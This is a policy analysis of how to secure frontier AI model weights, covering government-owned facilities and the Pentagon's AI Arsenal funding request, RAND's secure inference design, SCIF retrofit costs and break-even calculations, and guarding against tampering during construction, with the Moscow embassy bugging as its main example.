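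## The case for government-owned secure facilities

A government that doubts companies will protect their most sensitive models can put those models in buildings it owns or controls. Supporters argue that only a state can check staff against intelligence records, approve a building for secret material and pay for SL5 without expecting a profit. Most commercial AI could stay where it is, because few models would justify the expense.

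### What a state can do that a company cannot

Vetting is the strongest argument for government ownership. A company can interview applicants, call their referees and read public records. It can't find out whether an intelligence service has seen an applicant meeting a foreign agent, but a government investigator can ask. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that companies may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies to protect themselves against states, especially at the upper end of SL4 and at SL5.

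Government vetting misses some people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed two polygraph tests during that time. So a state-run site would still need rules such as the SL5 draft's requirement for two authorised people in the most protected areas.

The state can also supply a more independent accreditor than the company officer who would approve a hall under the SL5 draft. A government inspector's employer loses no income while a hall stays closed, although an agency with a political deadline may have other reasons to open it early.

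When deciding how much to spend on security, a government can count harm that a company ignores. In the earlier example, paying for protection against state attackers left the company $100 million worse off, but the country as a whole would gain $800 million.

But a government can do all of this without owning the site. Many US defence contractors have SCIFs in their own offices, which the government accredits and cleared employees use. The government could accredit a private AI hall in the same way and cover the extra cost through a contract. Ownership mainly gives the state control when security and output conflict. A government that owns the facility can pause a training run or turn away a model without negotiating with a tenant, but one that is only the landlord loses much of its influence once the last hall is open.

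Belfield proposes shared ownership. The United States, its allies and AI companies would form a partnership and train the most advanced models at facilities with extensive security controls. They would start with a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Access to scarce AI chips would give companies and governments a reason to join.

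Part of Belfield's argument is financial. A leading training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment, which almost no company could afford. This is a good reason to expect very few owners, but it doesn't show that a state must be one of them, since Belfield accepts that the richest companies could still pay.

### The AI Arsenal request

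The US AI Action Plan called for standards for high-security military and intelligence data centres and told agencies to make more use of classified computing. It did not set a budget or number of sites for these centres, or require the government to own them.

In April 2026, the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computing in the fiscal year that began on 1 October, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The department would build SCIF-accredited data centres at several sites at the same time, then fill them with AI chips and supercomputers. Officials told DefenseScoop that the rest of the federal government would also benefit.

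The Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name) requests a larger sum, $46 billion, for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The $29.5 billion is probably part of that sum, since both would come from the same $350 billion in one-off funding and pay for government-owned AI computing. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment.

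The Department of War's plan includes regional computing centres inside and outside the continental United States, a central capacity for training, and smaller units in containers for use in the field. The department would also invest in some facilities that contractors own and operate, so even this programme would not be wholly state-owned.

Officials justify government ownership mainly on efficiency grounds. They say the department now wastes money by buying scattered clusters of chips as needs arise, and that buying centrally would give it more bargaining power. Protecting model weights from foreign states is a minor part of their published case.

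SCIF accreditation would provide protection against intruders and eavesdroppers, but it would not bring a site to SL5, which also requires hardware limits on outgoing data and chips that can protect weights from the host server. A data hall could pass its SCIF inspection with servers that lack these protections. The department could address this by naming a required Security Level in the specification before it orders the chips.

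### What Congress has done with the request

By 5 December 2026, Congress had not approved any of the $29.5 billion. The administration had requested all of it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority, and nothing for the AI Arsenal in the annual defence budget. The Congressional Research Service's summer review of the committees' bills listed no money for the programme from either armed services committee or the House Appropriations Committee.

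The reconciliation bill made little progress. In July, House Republicans proposed a plan with only $60 billion for defence, according to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026). The AI Arsenal alone would have taken almost half of that. The House adopted the budget resolution by two votes, but the Senate did not vote on one before the November midterm elections, when Democrats won control of both chambers from January.

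Senate appropriators then preserved part of the wider request in a bill that moves nearly $69 billion from the one-off package into the annual budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The priorities it lists include munitions, missile defence and drones, but not AI infrastructure.

In November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes for the full package, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said the administration was not considering reconciliation for next year. He was looking for "different vehicles" to reach the same total, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*. The annual budget is not a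 quick alternative, because none of the 12 spending bills had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, objects to one-off money for programmes with continuing costs. It also notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. The committee was writing about defence spending in general, but its objection to one-off funding applies well to secure data centres, where guards, vetting and replacement chips cost money every year. A site whose funding stopped after construction would soon have too few guards.

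Even so, agencies can write the standards the Action Plan called for without waiting for the $29.5 billion.

### RAND's design for a site that only runs finished models

A government with less to spend could start with the secure inference data centre that RAND proposed in August 2026. It is meant to reach SL5 by doing very little besides running finished models. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could in principle own one, but these uses suggest that most early customers would be governments.

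The design divides the site into strictly separated partitions. Taking over the partition that receives users' questions should not give an attacker access to the one that holds the weights.

One-way links, called data diodes, control the traffic between partitions. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. Data cannot travel backwards because the receiving end has no light source. This protection does not depend on software, so an attacker cannot switch it off remotely. However, the receiver cannot request lost data again, so the sender has to add enough extra information for the receiver to repair errors.

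A site that answers questions needs at least one path for incoming traffic and another for outgoing traffic. RAND therefore adds formally verified rules for exchanges between partitions. Engineers define which messages the system may pass, then prove mathematically that it follows those rules for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing can only try a sample. The proof can still give false assurance if the engineers wrote the wrong rule or the hardware does not behave as they assumed.

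Including few functions keeps a system small, which makes proofs much easier, and gives attackers less to exploit. In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, designers trace the security requirements from the overall plan down to individual circuits and build only the features the site needs.

The answers themselves remain a possible route for theft, since an attacker could hide pieces of the weights in them. But a site with a limited number of users can have a very narrow exit. Suppose 1,000 analysts each receive 500 words a minute, at six bytes a word:

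1,000 × 500 × 6 = 3,000,000 bytes per minute, or 50,000 bytes per second

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 50,000 bytes per second = 40,000,000 seconds, or about 463 days

Stealing a two-terabyte file of model weights would take more than 15 months, even if the thief used the whole connection and left no capacity for sending answers to the analysts. If the thief could compress the weights to one-sixteenth of their size, the theft would take 29 days, so the operators would still need to notice when answers stopped or looked strange.

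RAND says that governments and companies can build such sites now with proven technologies. The evidence for the individual parts is good. Classified networks and nuclear power stations have used data diodes for years, and researchers completed a formal proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, in 2009. Combining the parts around a large AI model is harder, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step. The design is meant to reach SL5, but showing that it does will require testing a prototype against attacks.

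The restrictions that make the site secure also limit what it can do. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as obstacles to general use. A customer could not let the model browse the web or connect it freely to company files. An analyst asking about that day's news would need someone to send it in through the approved path. Repairs would be slow because few technicians could enter.

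Training would be an even worse fit. Researchers change their code constantly in response to results, which fixed software rules out, and they need a steady supply of new data. If a company trains a model at an SL3 site and sends a copy to an SL5 inference site, a foreign intelligence service can steal it from the training site. RAND's design would fully protect the model only if the training site and every other copy had similar protection. It would better protect users' questions, which may themselves be secret and exist only at the inference site.

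### Public clusters built for wide access

State funding does not always lead to stricter access. Britain and the EU have paid for large AI clusters so that more people can use them, and the rules for users reflect that aim.

Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI machine, has more than 5,000 AI chips. The government paid for it, and the University of Bristol runs it as part of the national AI Research Resource, which offers computing time to academics and smaller companies. Applicants describe a project, and successful ones log in through their home institution's account and receive a temporary digital key. This is a sensible way to confirm who a user is, but it relies on universities and employers to know their own people and does not check for links to foreign intelligence.

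In the EU, a public body called the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking owns or co-owns a network of supercomputers, which research centres in member states host and operate. Eligibility depends largely on where an applicant is based. As in Britain, reviewers mainly consider whether the project merits the computing time. EuroHPC's "AI Factories" add support for start-ups and small companies.

Open access has caused security problems before. In May 2020, intruders used stolen logins to enter academic supercomputers in several European countries, and operators took machines offline, including ARCHER in Edinburgh. Some of the intruders were mining cryptocurrency. This was a modest threat on RAND's scale, but it interrupted research across the continent.

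These clusters need to be open to the researchers they exist to serve, and an SL5 regime would exclude many of those researchers. Most of the models on these clusters are also less valuable to a spy than a leading company's unreleased model. It would be better to move an unusually sensitive project elsewhere, or to give it a separate hall with its own staff and network.

The planned EU AI gigafactories make the choice harder. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, enough to train very large models. They would be public-private partnerships, with private investors expected to supply most of the money. A gigafactory could therefore hold weights as valuable as those at a private US site, while its public funders would also want start-ups and researchers to have access.

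The AI Act would require a company that trained a systemic-risk model there to protect the model, but the company would not control how the operator vetted the building's other users. The funding agreement is a good place to settle this, since the EU and national governments can make their contribution conditional on separate protected halls, a common vetting standard and a named Security Level. Those terms are much easier to agree before the consortium orders its chips.

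### Arguments against state ownership

A government that alone controlled the most capable models could use them to monitor critics or keep itself in power, and the secrecy that kept spies out would help hide the abuse. Belfield proposes that allied governments and companies share control, and expects such a partnership to be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by one state or by large technology companies.

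Sharing the models among governments helps only if each partner can block misuse, for example through a rule that two governments must approve any new use. Sharing also makes the models harder to secure, because each partner adds people who need vetting, and a spy in the least secure country's service could expose everyone's work. Leaving the models with companies avoids neither problem. A company's leaders could also misuse a powerful model, and voters cannot remove them.

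The fate of the AI Arsenal request supports the complaint that governments buy too slowly. If approval and construction take three years, the chips specified at the start may be well out of date when the site opens. Supporters can reply that contractors could build and run the sites, as Nevo proposes, and that officials could choose the chips last. This would speed up construction, but contractors would still have to wait for Congress to provide the money. Delay matters less for a small inference site, which can do useful work with older chips, than for a training site meant to keep up with private companies.

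Putting the best models in a few places also makes it easier for an attacker to find them. For theft, this may be an acceptable risk, because RAND advises keeping fewer copies of the weights and a few sites are easier to guard well. The risk is harder to accept for sabotage, because an attack on one of two sites could stop half the work. The Pentagon's plan for several sites would limit that damage, but each extra site that runs a model needs another copy of the weights and another set of trusted staff.

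State ownership does not guarantee good security either. In July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12, a government-owned nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. These failures weaken the claim that a state will protect a site simply because it takes the threat seriously. They are also a reason for outsiders to test government sites as thoroughly as private ones.

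Such testing is harder when the site is secret. Anthropic published a change that narrowed its security standard in 2025, so outside researchers could criticise it. They might never learn of a similar change at a classified facility. Defenders of state ownership can point to cleared inspectors, auditors and legislative committees, who can see material that companies would never show the public. But there are few such people, and some answer to the officials they are supposed to check.

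Belfield wants government AI safety institutes and other independent bodies to test private developers' advanced models. Cleared staff from the same institutes could test models at state facilities. At a site like RAND's, they would have to do much of the testing before the model was installed, because fixed software and narrow links would make it hard to use their tools afterwards.

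## Which protections can be added after a facility is built

A government can delay paying for SL5 if operators can add the missing protections later at a tolerable price. The SL5 Task Force says operators cannot add them at short notice, while supporters of a phased approach would rather wait until the requirements are clearer. Some protections are much easier to add later than others. The times below are rough and assume that the data hall is already running.

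| Protection | Time to add it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, stricter permissions, fewer people with access | Weeks to months | Staff have to change how they work |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Months | Engineers may have to reroute cables through one exit |
| Shielding and continuous walls | One to two years or more | Builders have to empty the hall and open the walls |
| Separate power and cooling | More than a year | Equipment arrives slowly, and halls may share plant |
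| Distance from neighbours | Often impossible | Someone else owns the land |
| Security features in AI chips | Years | Designers must include them before manufacture |
| Vetted workforce | Up to several years | Investigators, legal powers and suitable recruits are scarce |

Getting chips and staff takes as long for a new building as for an old one. Operators replace their chips every few years anyway, so they can install more secure ones in an existing building as soon as those are available. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights among the ten most important projects in the field, but engineers still have to develop it.

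### Why walls and cooling are hard to change

Crews can't reach most shielding once a room is finished. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) describes copper or aluminium foil installed behind the drywall, with conductive tape along the overlapping seams and conductive sealant around every opening. Radio signals escape through gaps, so covering only the accessible parts of a wall isn't enough. The engineer Josh Foerschler describes a retrofitted SCIF as a room within a room. Workers strip the space to its bare walls and will probably replace the power, computing and ventilation systems. The advantage over a new building is that the utility connections are already there.

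Cooling makes a data hall harder to convert than an office. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that new plumbing rules are pushing kitchens and toilets outside the secure perimeter of some offices. But an AI hall needs pipes inside to cool its chips, so builders would have to treat each pipe where it crosses the shielded wall.

Splitting shared power or cooling is also slow. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reports that switchgear, generators and cooling systems, like transformers, often take more than a year to arrive. *Integrated Design Principles*, from the heating and cooling engineering society ASHRAE, recommends designing power and cooling as one system from the start. If two halls share a cooling loop, separating them later means redesigning both and probably shutting each one down for a time.

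If a data hall is built 30 metres from a public road, the operator can increase that distance only by getting the road moved or starting again elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, says it can take more than four years to get from buying land to a finished data centre.

### What it costs to convert a room

The best evidence on retrofitting comes from sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), because a 2025 revision of the ICD 705 specifications strengthened the shielding rules for rooms already in use. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) expect many, perhaps most, existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild. They warn that a retrofit may cost more than starting again and that nobody can use the room during the work. In *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025), Area Development also expects some upgrades to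 involve demolition back to the building's shell.

Area Development puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. For a hypothetical data hall of 100,000 square feet:

100,000 × $500 = $50 million

100,000 × $1,000 = $100 million

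Shielding an AI hall would cost more per square foot than shielding an office because of the hall's power and cooling, but it would still be a fairly small part of the total construction cost. FMJ's *Cooling, Power & Speed* puts construction of an AI-optimised facility at more than $20 million per megawatt, or more than $2 billion for 100 megawatts.

Shielding is cheaper still when it is designed in from the start. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) contains a formula for new buildings. In its sample figures, which include security staff for the project, a SCIF costs 2.7 times as much as ordinary office space without shielding and 3.5 times as much with it. Shielding therefore adds about $200 per square foot in 2012 prices, or $20 million for 100,000 square feet. The guidance expired in 2014 and uses administrative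 buildings as its baseline, so the ratios are more useful than the prices.

These estimates cover weaker shielding than the SL5 draft requires for racks in a weight enclave. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, the required shielding takes a six-sided enclosure with special doors and filters, which ordinary ICD 705 construction does not provide. The draft applies the requirement to racks rather than the whole hall, so an operator could install shielded racks when it replaces its chips, as long as the hall has enough space and cooling.

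Conversion is also slow. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) says planning, construction and accreditation usually take 12 to 24 months or longer. Stolley and colleagues allow 12 to 18 months for accreditation alone, and Area Development warned that that time could double as firms rushed to upgrade. Bryan Construction's *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play* also reports waits of up to a year for soundproof doors and power filters. An operator that started with an ordinary hall would have little chance of meeting the Task Force's six-month target.

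Most of these figures come from firms that sell construction, property or legal services to people who need a SCIF. The government should have better ones, because section 6308 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gave each intelligence agency until 16 June 2026 to estimate the cost of bringing its SCIFs up to ICD 705. However, the agencies only have to send the results to congressional committees. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, thinks upgrades across the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions.

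Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, moved to classified work much faster. The laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, built Venado in 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia AI chips and first used it for unclassified science (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). In January 2025 it announced that Venado would move to a classified network, and by 28 August, about seven months later, the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model there. But *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) quotes an official who says the plan had always been to move the machine, and the laboratory already had guards, cleared staff and classified networks. Venado is therefore good evidence that a prepared site can switch quickly, but it provides little evidence about a commercial hall whose owner never expected to convert it.

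### The break-even rule

Preparing now pays if its extra cost is less than the chance that the site will need the higher level, multiplied by the cost of a later retrofit and the operation lost during the work:

extra cost now < chance of needing it × (retrofit cost + lost operation)

Suppose preparation adds $300 million to the cost of a site, and a later retrofit would cost $2 billion, including losses from downtime. Both figures are invented.

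$300 million ÷ $2 billion = 15 per cent

A developer who thinks the chance is above 15 per cent should prepare now, and one who thinks it is lower should wait.

Most of the $2 billion could be lost income. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example earns $4.8 million a day, so closing it for a year would lose about $1.75 billion in income and leave $250 million for the building work. The true loss would be smaller, because the operator would save electricity and might use some of the chips elsewhere. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, from the investor newsletter ambitioncapital, estimates that a one-year delay reduces the value of a new 100-megawatt site by $550 million. It also reports that one developer paid $55.1 million to finish a project four months sooner. If a year's closure cost $550 million, the total would fall to $800 million and the break-even chance would rise to about 38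 per cent.

The length of the closure therefore matters more than the price of the shielding. An operator has less reason to prepare early if it can wait to add the shielding until its chips are due for replacement, when it would have to empty much of the hall anyway.

The probability in the formula should also account for whether suitable chips and staff will be available. If a site has a 20 per cent chance of needing SL5, but only a 50 per cent chance of getting suitable chips in time, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will need SL5 and that early building work will help deliver it. Without SL5, the shielding would still help against weaker attackers.

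### A site with four halls

A site that opens in stages has another choice, because some of its halls are not yet built when the owner decides. For the hypothetical four-hall site from earlier, dividing the invented figures equally gives a cost of $75 million to prepare each hall during construction and $500 million to retrofit one, including lost operation. Halls 1 and 2 are running without any preparation when the owner learns that its next model will need the higher level.

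| Choice | Further cost | Halls fit for the most sensitive models |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofit halls 1 and 2, and build halls 3 and 4 to the higher level | $1.15 billion | Four |
| Leave halls 1 and 2 alone, and build halls 3 and 4 to the higher level | $150 million | Two |

Keeping sensitive models in halls 3 and 4 saves $1 billion, and halls 1 and 2 can keep earning money from ordinary work. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows protected and ordinary areas to share a facility in this way if no network path connects the ordinary areas to protected information. However, the owner cannot use all four halls for one protected training run. That may not matter for inference or for a model that fits in two halls, but it could rule out the largest runs.

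This option weakens the case for preparing halls 1 and 2 at the start. Preparing them costs $150 million, and it saves $1 billion only if the sensitive work turns out to need all four halls. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of that once SL5 becomes necessary:

$150 million ÷ (0.4 × $1 billion) = 37.5 per cent

The owner would have to think SL5 fairly likely before preparing the first two halls for it. It can leave the decision on halls 3 and 4 until their architects fix the layout, but it has to choose their plots and utilities much earlier. These two halls should get the plots farthest from the road and from other tenants, with their own cable routes, power and cooling. The lease can include advance approval for future security works and terms for who pays for them, as Stolley and colleagues advise for SCIFs.

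### When the requirements change

Early spending can be wasted if the final rules differ, and US rules for secure rooms have changed direction several times since 2022. In November 2022, the Defense Intelligence Agency ordered shielding for every SCIF, old or new. It withdrew the order four days later but advised planners to consider shielding in future SCIFs, according to Chance, in *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says*. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence gave all US SCIFs until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) says this shocked the defence industry, where private firms have more than ten thousand secure areas of various kinds.

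On 4 May 2026 the government withdrew its requirement for upgrade plans. Many contractors had built their plans around 2028. Cushman & Wakefield notes that the current specifications still apply, but that a revision is coming and will cover rooms that are already accredited. A firm that hurried to finish early may therefore have to rebuild again. INSA, a trade association for intelligence contractors, complains in *Building a Secure Tomorrow* that earlier changes imposed significant costs on companies whose facilities had already passed. An SL5 hall built to the 2026 draft would run the same risk.

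Governments also sometimes suspend inspection requirements shortly before they take effect. Robinson, Jefcoat and colleagues (2026) report in *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2* that on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended a requirement for outside assessments of contractors' cybersecurity, about four months before the deadline. Contractors still had to protect the data and could still face fraud claims. Those who had spent money on better security still benefited from it, but those who had rushed to buy an assessment may have wasted their money.

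If there is only an even chance that early work will meet the final standard, the break-even chance in the original example doubles:

$300 million ÷ (0.5 × $2 billion) = 30 per cent

A developer can reduce this risk by paying for extra space now and leaving the fittings until later. Suppose $60 million buys wider gaps around the halls, stronger floors, and spare routes for cables and pipes, which together cut the cost of a later retrofit by $1 billion. The spending breaks even if the chance of needing that retrofit is 6 per cent. These figures are invented too, but extra space would be useful under almost any version of the rules, whereas a particular grade of foil might not be. It would also help with ordinary upgrades because, according to ASHRAE, chips and cooling are changing faster than buildings can be designed.

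### What a retrofit cannot undo

Security added after a spy has copied a model's weights can protect only later models. A retrofit may also leave in place a device that someone hid in a cable, cooling unit or power system before it was installed. IAPS considers this form of tampering neglected. Builders who strip a hall might find a device behind a panel, but they could miss one built into the structure, which is where Soviet workers put the bugs at the US embassy in Moscow.

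Moving a model from hall 1 to hall 3 has the same weakness. A foreign state may already have a copy, and if an attacker tampered with the training, the hidden flaw moves with the model. The owner would need to train its most sensitive models in the protected halls from the beginning.

The break-even rule can include this risk by adding the harm expected while the site waits for a retrofit. Suppose that harm is $1 billion, of which $100 million would fall on the company, as in the earlier example about underinvestment. The government and the company then get different answers:

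Government: $300 million ÷ ($2 billion + $1 billion) = 10 per cent

Company: $300 million ÷ ($2 billion + $100 million) = about 14 per cent

If the government and the company both put the chance of needing SL5 at 12 per cent, the government should want the preparation and the company should refuse to pay for it. The preparation would cost the company $300 million and save it an expected $252 million, so a public contribution of a little over $48 million would be enough to change its decision.

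## How access is restricted while a site is under construction

Until a data hall holds model weights, access rules mainly stop attackers from hiding devices in its structure for later theft or sabotage. On a site that opens in stages, they also keep builders away from the halls already in use.

A large AI campus can have thousands of workers on site at the peak of construction. Many stay for only a few weeks, and most work for subcontractors that the owner did not choose. The walls are open for months, and the doors may have no locks. Lorries deliver chillers, switchgear and generators that a guard can't search without taking them apart.

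Many organizations also see plans of the building. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy wants to review all drawings for utility lines before it grants rights of way to the power, gas, water and communications companies. Part of the land belongs to a national historical park, where the parties to a preservation agreement also have to accept the design. Few of these people need to know where the most sensitive rooms are, so the owner can give them drawings that leave out the interior. Subcontractors need more detail and may be less able to protect it. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2026) lists secure servers and file transfers among the demands on design teams, and notes that passing such demands down to small businesses is difficult and costly.

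### The US embassy in Moscow

The US embassy in Moscow is an extreme example of what builders can hide in a structure. According to the embassy's *About the Embassy*, a 1972 agreement had the Soviet side supply the materials for the foundations and frame of a new eight-storey office building and build both. The Americans would finish the inside of the top four floors with workers and materials they chose. This kept Soviet workers from finishing the most sensitive rooms but let them build the frame around them.

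Construction of the new US embassy in Moscow began in 1979. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, later investigated what went wrong. In *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, Hyde (1990) reported that the contract allowed the State Department only nine supervisors on site and that sometimes as few as five were present. The Soviets also cast concrete columns and beams elsewhere, so even a much larger on-site team would have missed part of the work.

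According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*, the State Department's head of diplomatic security told Congress in 1987 that the department had expected listening devices from the start and had planned to find them. In 1980 a KGB defector, Victor Sheymov, warned that the devices would be inside the concrete and steel, where nobody could remove them all. Hyde writes that the United States obtained independent confirmation in 1982, yet work continued for three more years. He thinks the likely reasons were overconfidence in the intelligence agencies and the State Department's wish to avoid a diplomatic row.

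In August 1985 the United States locked Soviet workers out of the construction site of its new Moscow embassy. *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet from GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports that inspectors then found the building "permeated" with eavesdropping devices. Arthur Hartman, the ambassador at the time, recalled in an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that American workers had come to work on the sensitive rooms but gave up because they could not clear the building of devices. Hyde (1990), in *Embassy Moscow*, explained that many devices were inside structural parts, and that engineers feared further digging would weaken the building. Searchers also could not tell whether they had found every device, because a careful attacker may leave a few for them to find.

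In 1989 the administration proposed to demolish everything above the basement and rebuild it for $270 million. Security items made up most of that sum, and Hyde estimated the demolition at about $10 million. Congress did not fund the plan. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported on a compromise, nicknamed the "top hat", to add new secure floors using American materials, workers and supervisors. In the final version, American firms with Top Secret clearances took the building down to its sixth-floor slab and added four floors and a penthouse. Staff could move in from May 2000, nearly 15 years after the lockout.

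The Seattle Times' *Behind The Veil, New U.S. Embassy Rises In Moscow* (1997) gave the cost as $240 million, or $376 million including the money spent before the halt. According to GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987), the State Department originally expected the whole complex to cost $75 million to $100 million. The $376 million total is almost four times the top of that range, without adjusting for inflation. The bugs were only part of the reason for the increase, which GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) also attributed to inflation, new requirements and a Soviet contractor short of skilled workers.

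A repeat on this scale is improbable because an AI developer is unlikely to let a rival state build its data halls. But developers do buy prefabricated power and cooling units, which other firms assemble out of the developer's sight. The case is also strong evidence against relying on a search after the walls are closed. The Americans eventually kept the suspect lower floors for clerical and other less sensitive work and moved secret work into new space, a remedy similar to the cheaper option for a half-built four-hall site.

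### ICD 705 procedures inside the United States

Current US rules are meant to prevent tampering during construction. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) sets out the procedures for SCIFs. Officials have since revised the specifications, so a developer would need to check the current text.

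The main responsibility lies with the accrediting official, who decides whether the finished room may hold classified information, and the site security manager, who handles security on the project. The manager writes a construction security plan, which the official approves before the construction contract is awarded. In SAME's planning steps, work on the plan begins before the owner asks for bids, so builders can account for the cost of following it.

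The construction security plan for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) covers how drawings are handled, how workers are chosen and how entry to the site is controlled. The specifications suggest identity checks, random searches, vehicle inspections and barriers, but do not require all of them. The site security manager inspects the work periodically and reports any violation to the accrediting official within three business days. If crews are renovating a SCIF that is still in use, barriers must keep them away from the staff and block their view of the staff's work.

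Builders should be US companies employing US citizens. They may also employ "US persons", a category that includes permanent residents and refugees. If any workers are not US citizens, the official must make sure that the project takes extra precautions and records them in the plan. The domestic rules do not generally require builders to hold security clearances.

The official can also call for construction surveillance technicians, who watch the crews and inspect what they bring in. For overseas projects, the specifications require technicians to have Top Secret clearances and training in both surveillance and the building trades.

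A lease that required only "ICD 705 construction" would leave several of the strongest protections to one official's judgement. The SL5 draft worsens this problem because its section on *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* lets the site security manager also be the accrediting authority. The same person could then write the construction security plan, approve it and later declare the hall secure.

### Stricter rules for building abroad

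The specifications are much stricter outside the United States. They sort locations by the threat of technical spying and by how vulnerable the building is. The table gives the main rules for SCIFs outside embassy compounds.

| Measure | Inside the US | Abroad, low or medium threat | Abroad, high or critical threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards during construction | No general requirement | Required | Required, with cleared Americans protecting the most vulnerable sites |
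| Workers who close and finish the walls | US citizens preferred | Americans with Secret clearances | Americans with Top Secret clearances |
| Surveillance technicians | If the official requires them | From the start of work on the SCIF or main utilities | Also during work on neighbouring public or office areas |
| Share of materials chosen at random from general stock | No equivalent rule | Up to 35 per cent | Up to 25 per cent |

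A project that uses only contractors with Top Secret clearances does not need surveillance technicians. On US military bases abroad, the official can accept other precautions in place of the technicians and can allow foreign firms to do general construction. Workers from countries that pose a critical threat of technical spying may not take part in the construction.

Uncleared workers abroad provide personal details and, where local law allows, fingerprints. The site security manager keeps a list of everyone who worked on the project and records any worker who leaves in unusual circumstances. The uncleared workers can install main utilities while technicians watch, especially where lines enter the secure area and when crews fill in trenches. An AI campus would benefit from the same precaution because it has many power cables, water pipes and fibre ducts.

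Random selection makes it hard for a supplier to know which materials will go into the secure room. Suppose a supplier hides a device in one of 100 wall panels and the builders choose 35 at random. The supplier has a 35 per cent chance of success. If the supplier hides devices in five panels, the chance that the builders miss them all is:

(65 × 64 × 63 × 62 × 61) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = about 11 per cent

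At least one device would then reach the secure room 89 per cent of the time, and still 77 per cent of the time if the builders choose only 25 panels. Random selection is therefore weak against an attacker who can afford many devices, as the Soviet Union could in Moscow. The specifications allow builders to exceed the limits only if they can inspect each item.

Materials that inspectors cannot check, or lack the equipment to check, need secure transport. If a courier loses sight of such a shipment, nobody may use it in a SCIF. After arrival, the materials go into a locked store under the control of cleared Americans. The store can be a room with solid walls from floor to ceiling, or an alarmed shipping container inside a secure perimeter.

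New SCIFs in the highest-risk locations need a technical search for hidden devices before they open. So does any uncontrolled space converted into a SCIF, which builders normally have to strip out first. If an AI site followed this rule, its owner could not simply declare an ordinary hall secure after uncleared crews had built it.

A domestic AI site would not need all these measures, but its lease could specify which ones apply. Even at SL5, it is not yet standard to assume that builders may be hostile. The unfinished *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for choosing controls, lists "Distrust Construction Firms" as an optional addition to its baseline.

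### Energy Department and military land

The government may not vet everyone who builds on publicly owned land. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order dated 31 March, generally requires a US citizen to approve each foreign national's access to the department's sites. Approval lasts up to two years for people from countries on a sensitive list and for anyone entering a more restricted area, and up to four years in other cases. It never outlasts the person's legal immigration status. A separate law bars citizens and agents of certain countries from specified facilities.

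However, the order exempts foreign nationals who do construction work in General Access Areas, the least restricted parts of a site. Delivery, service and vendor staff are also exempt there, and in other areas if they are escorted at all times. If the department treats the unrestricted land at Oak Ridge as a General Access Area, foreign builders could work there without individual approval, and any vetting would depend on the lease.

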